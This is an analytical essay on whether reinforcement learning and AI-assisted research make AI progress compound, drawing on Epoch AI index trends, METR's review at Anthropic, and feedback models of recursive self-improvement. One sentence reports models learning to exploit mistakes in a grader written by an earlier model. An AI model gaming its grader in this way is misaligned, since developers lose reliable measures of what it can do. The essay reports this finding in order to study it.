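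Even reliable transfer could be a one-time gain. To demonstrate compounding, a developer would have to show that each new domain takes less RL compute to learn than the one before. The closest result so far is the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which one round of RL made the next one possible, but only when the two sets of puzzles were similar.

### Self-play and repeated rounds

AlphaZero is the historical precedent for a system that generates its own training data. It plays against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does, and the rules of the game determine every result without error. A better network also makes the tree search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

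Whether this counts as compounding depends on how strength is measured. For Jones's Hex agents, each equal gain in Elo required ten times as much compute as the last. But the same trend means that their odds of winning grew faster than compute, in proportion to compute raised to the power 1.25. In Connect Four the exponent was only 0.55, and in Hex progress ended once agents played perfectly.

A language model has no natural opponent to train against, and most of its tasks have no perfect way to check answers. Theorem proving comes closest to an exception, because a program can check every proof. Even there, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* could describe its theorem prover's progress with a sigmoid, a curve that levels off.

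Developers can restart progress after it slows, as Liu and colleagues did by giving their model more rollouts per prompt. On maths, however, progress slowed again, with nearly all of the new gain coming in the first 123 of 174 hours.

Training on one model's outputs can also transfer its gains to another model. For example, Nvidia's model trained on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, which made it stronger before its own RL began. Gains would compound if a model trained this way then produced better examples than the ones it learned from, and the next model trained on those examples improved even faster.

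Models may soon supply tasks as well as examples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI systems could help design future RL environments. That would ease a shortage of tasks. But if a model also writes the grader and makes mistakes in it, its successor may learn to exploit them, as Egashira and colleagues' models did.

A round of RL can even make the next one less productive, if it removes rare solutions that the next round would have reinforced.

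### A straight line made of saturating curves

A model can improve steadily overall even if its score on each set of tasks levels off. Suppose a developer trains a model on three sets of tasks, and the score on each follows a sigmoid from 0 to 1 with a B of 2. The midpoints are at 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁵ units of compute.

| Compute | Easy set | Medium set | Hard set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
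| 10³ | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 10⁴ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10⁵ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10⁶ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Between 10³ and 10⁵ units, the average rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The easy set is nearly saturated by 10⁴, but gains on the medium set and then the hard set keep the average rising. The average alone would show no sign of saturation until the hard set was saturated too.

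The gain from 0.17 to 0.50 takes 9,000 units of compute, and the equal gain from 0.50 to 0.83 takes 90,000. In this pattern, called replenishment, new tasks replace exhausted ones while the gain per unit of compute keeps falling. The developer could extend the line by adding task sets with midpoints at 10⁶ and 10⁷, as long as someone can supply the tasks and pay for the compute.

If gains compounded, learning each set would reduce the training needed for the next. The easy set might take 1,000 units to reach its midpoint, the medium set another 800 and the hard set another 640. The midpoints would then fall at 1,000, 1,800 and 2,440 units.

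Plotting results by date makes the two cases harder to tell apart. If the developer multiplies compute by ten every year, the average in the table rises by 0.33 a year. If the developer does so every six months, the average rises by 0.67 a year, even though each tenfold increase adds the same amount.

### The capability record since 2024

Most public evidence tracks AI progress by date. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the top score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete began to rise 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing use of RL.

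To test whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes that acceleration to reasoning models.

The pace has since stayed roughly constant. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, gaining 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. The pace was nearly the same before and after GPT-5. The best score rose from 136.6 to 150.0 between September 2024 and August 2025 (14.8 points a year), and then to 162.5 by June 2026 (14.9 points a year).

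This fits the stacked-curves explanation, in which developers added tasks and compute as older sources of improvement ran out, but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the later trend also reflects larger pretraining runs, better data and any other changes.

The index also has no natural unit. A 10-point gain at the top may represent more or less new ability than a 10-point gain at the bottom. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before fitting a trend, and a straight line on that scale means exponential growth in hours. The same progress can therefore look steady on one measure and accelerating on another.

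The dates make it unlikely that AI caused the 2024 acceleration by helping researchers, which would have been evidence of feedback. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Popst argues that the acceleration came at least 18 months before coding agents gave researchers much help. That figure is based on anecdotes, but Anthropic did not release its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025, ten months after the break that Epoch AI found.

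Popst instead suspects a temporary acceleration. Developers were scaling up expensive methods, such as RL, from very low starting points, and they can't keep multiplying their spending at that rate. The slope would therefore rise for a while and then fall. The record up to mid-2026 shows the rise but no fall yet.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's 5 November report. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period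 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls that figure very uncertain. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with these models included, one can no longer argue that the only change in pace was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos, as someone looking only at public models could.

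Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the work.

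METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. However, further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

### One rise at each developer

The blogger nostalgebraist answered METR's report in November 2026 with a simpler reading of the scores, in which the slope rises once for OpenAI and once for Anthropic, at different dates. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. For each period, the table shows the gain from the first model to the last, divided by the time between their releases.

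| Developer | Models | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | September 2025 to July 2026 | 18.0 |

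OpenAI's pace rose sharply with its first reasoning models and did not rise again in the following period. Anthropic's pace rose about a year later, by a factor of 1.4. That increase is within the margin of error, because the 90% intervals for single models span several points. At their extremes, these intervals would allow a pace of 10 to 17 points a year before September 2025 and 13 to 24 afterwards. METR's stronger result depends on the unreleased models.

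Two rises at different dates are consistent with each developer adopting something new once and then settling at a faster pace. Coding agents may also have helped at Anthropic. If agents caused the rise there, however, OpenAI should have a second rise once its researchers use them as heavily as Anthropic's do.

The published scores may stop too early to show compounding. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces from an OpenAI report, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. OpenAI's last model in the table came out in July, before most of that increase, and new research takes time to reach a released model.

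A one-off rise in resources can also look like the start of an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that an earlier jump on agentic tasks rested on a single data point. An unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump, and developers could not sustain such increases. METR's finding about compute is evidence against that explanation for Anthropic's recent models.

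### When research feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define such an acceleration as one that AI systems can keep going without more researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

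Efficiency here means the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles efficiency. A gain in efficiency makes models more capable, the models add to research effort, and the research raises efficiency again. The strength of each step is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If the product of these elasticities is below 1, each cycle produces a smaller gain than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

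The paper fills in the numbers as follows:

1. **Return to research.** Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so their growth rates are equal and the return is about 1.
2. **Capability gained from efficiency.** Epoch AI's index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The paper assumes that better methods have the same effect as more compute.
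3. **Research effort gained from capability.** Nobody has measured this directly, so the paper works out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, which means that each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold increase in productivity. That is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect per point to be growing.

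To meet the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or nearly 12. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The match is probably a coincidence. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If the internal model scores above Opus 4.8, as seems likely, the productivity gain per point is also smaller.

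Outside estimates are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic is sped up about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. The best Anthropic model in Epoch AI's table at that time scored 13 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a 1.6-fold speed-up works out to less than 4% per point.

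The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of progress in efficiency vary widely. The next table shows the threshold for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
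| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. The paper's conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore depends on a number that researchers estimate at anywhere from 2.5 to 10. RL adds to the uncertainty because developers have published few of their RL scaling laws or compute figures.

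### Why an acceleration might stop

Feedback can be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give a case in which AI improves only one of two necessary processes. Suppose generating rollouts and updating the model each account for half the cost of an RL run. If agents make generation ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Making generation free would save only another 5% of the original cost. Any further savings would have to come from the updates, which the agents have not improved.

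Tests of agents working alone suggest that the agents find the easy improvements first. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Volunteers had already made it 33 times faster to train through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

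People can also become a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review is the new constraint at Anthropic now that its models write most of the code. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and review takes 20%, agents that write code instantly would make the project at most five times faster.

The evidence for each of these limits is too weak to rule out a large acceleration. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper make this point in a METR research note (2026). In its investigation at Anthropic, METR found no sign of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during that work and has little confidence in the finding.

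Anthropic's own figures show that AI research can become much more automated before the overall pace of progress clearly changes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled came two months later, after Anthropic had trained newer models, and the range of that estimate extends well below a doubling.

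### A pattern that would show compounding

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why speed is a poor test. His model borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 0.20, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.15, then R is 0.8, and the effect of an improvement shrinks from one development cycle to the next. Raising χ to 0.9 would increase R to 1.2, and the effect would grow with each cycle.

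Extra researchers or compute, which the formula leaves out, can speed up progress while R stays below 1. A system with R just above 1 may amplify improvements so slowly that its progress looks ordinary. Even when R is far above 1, the time needed to develop each successor limits the speed. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement's effect can't double in much less than ten months.

A study of one developer could also miss the effect, because developers learn from one another. Suppose two developers each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from their rival's. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

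A single rise in slope could come from a new training method, a burst of spending, a larger pretraining run, or a lasting but constant amount of help from AI. If gains compound, the slope should keep rising after the first change, even when other inputs grow no faster. If a developer's pace goes from 6 points a year to 14 and stays there, that reflects a one-time improvement. A pace that rose from 6 to 8, 11 and then 15 points a year would be much better evidence of compounding.

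Constant and compounding gains take time to tell apart. At a constant 14 points a year, the index gains 28 points in two years. If the pace grew by 20% a year, the gain would be about 31 points. This 3-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's trend, whose 90% prediction interval for June 2026 runs from 158.9 to 166.9. After three years, the difference would be 9 points. The steady record since September 2024 therefore counts against rapid compounding, but doesn't rule out slow compounding.

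Developers could get an answer sooner by measuring inputs as well as results. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show whether extra AI labour can replace scarce inputs.

For RL itself, a developer could run a direct experiment:

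1. Prepare three new sets of tasks that the original model finds equally hard.
2. Train the model on them in turn, with the same amount of compute for each, and start each round from the model that the last one produced.
3. For comparison, train a fresh copy of the original model on each set separately.
4. Hold rollout length fixed, and count the compute spent on creating tasks and checking answers.

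If the fresh copies gain 10 points on every set, gains of 10, 12 and 15 for the model trained in sequence would be evidence of compounding. Gains of 10, 10 and 10 would mean that new tasks give the model more to learn, but that earlier training doesn't make later training more productive. Gains of 10, 6 and 3 would mean that earlier training makes later training less productive. The developer would need to repeat the experiment with the sets in a different order, since one set might happen to be good preparation for another.
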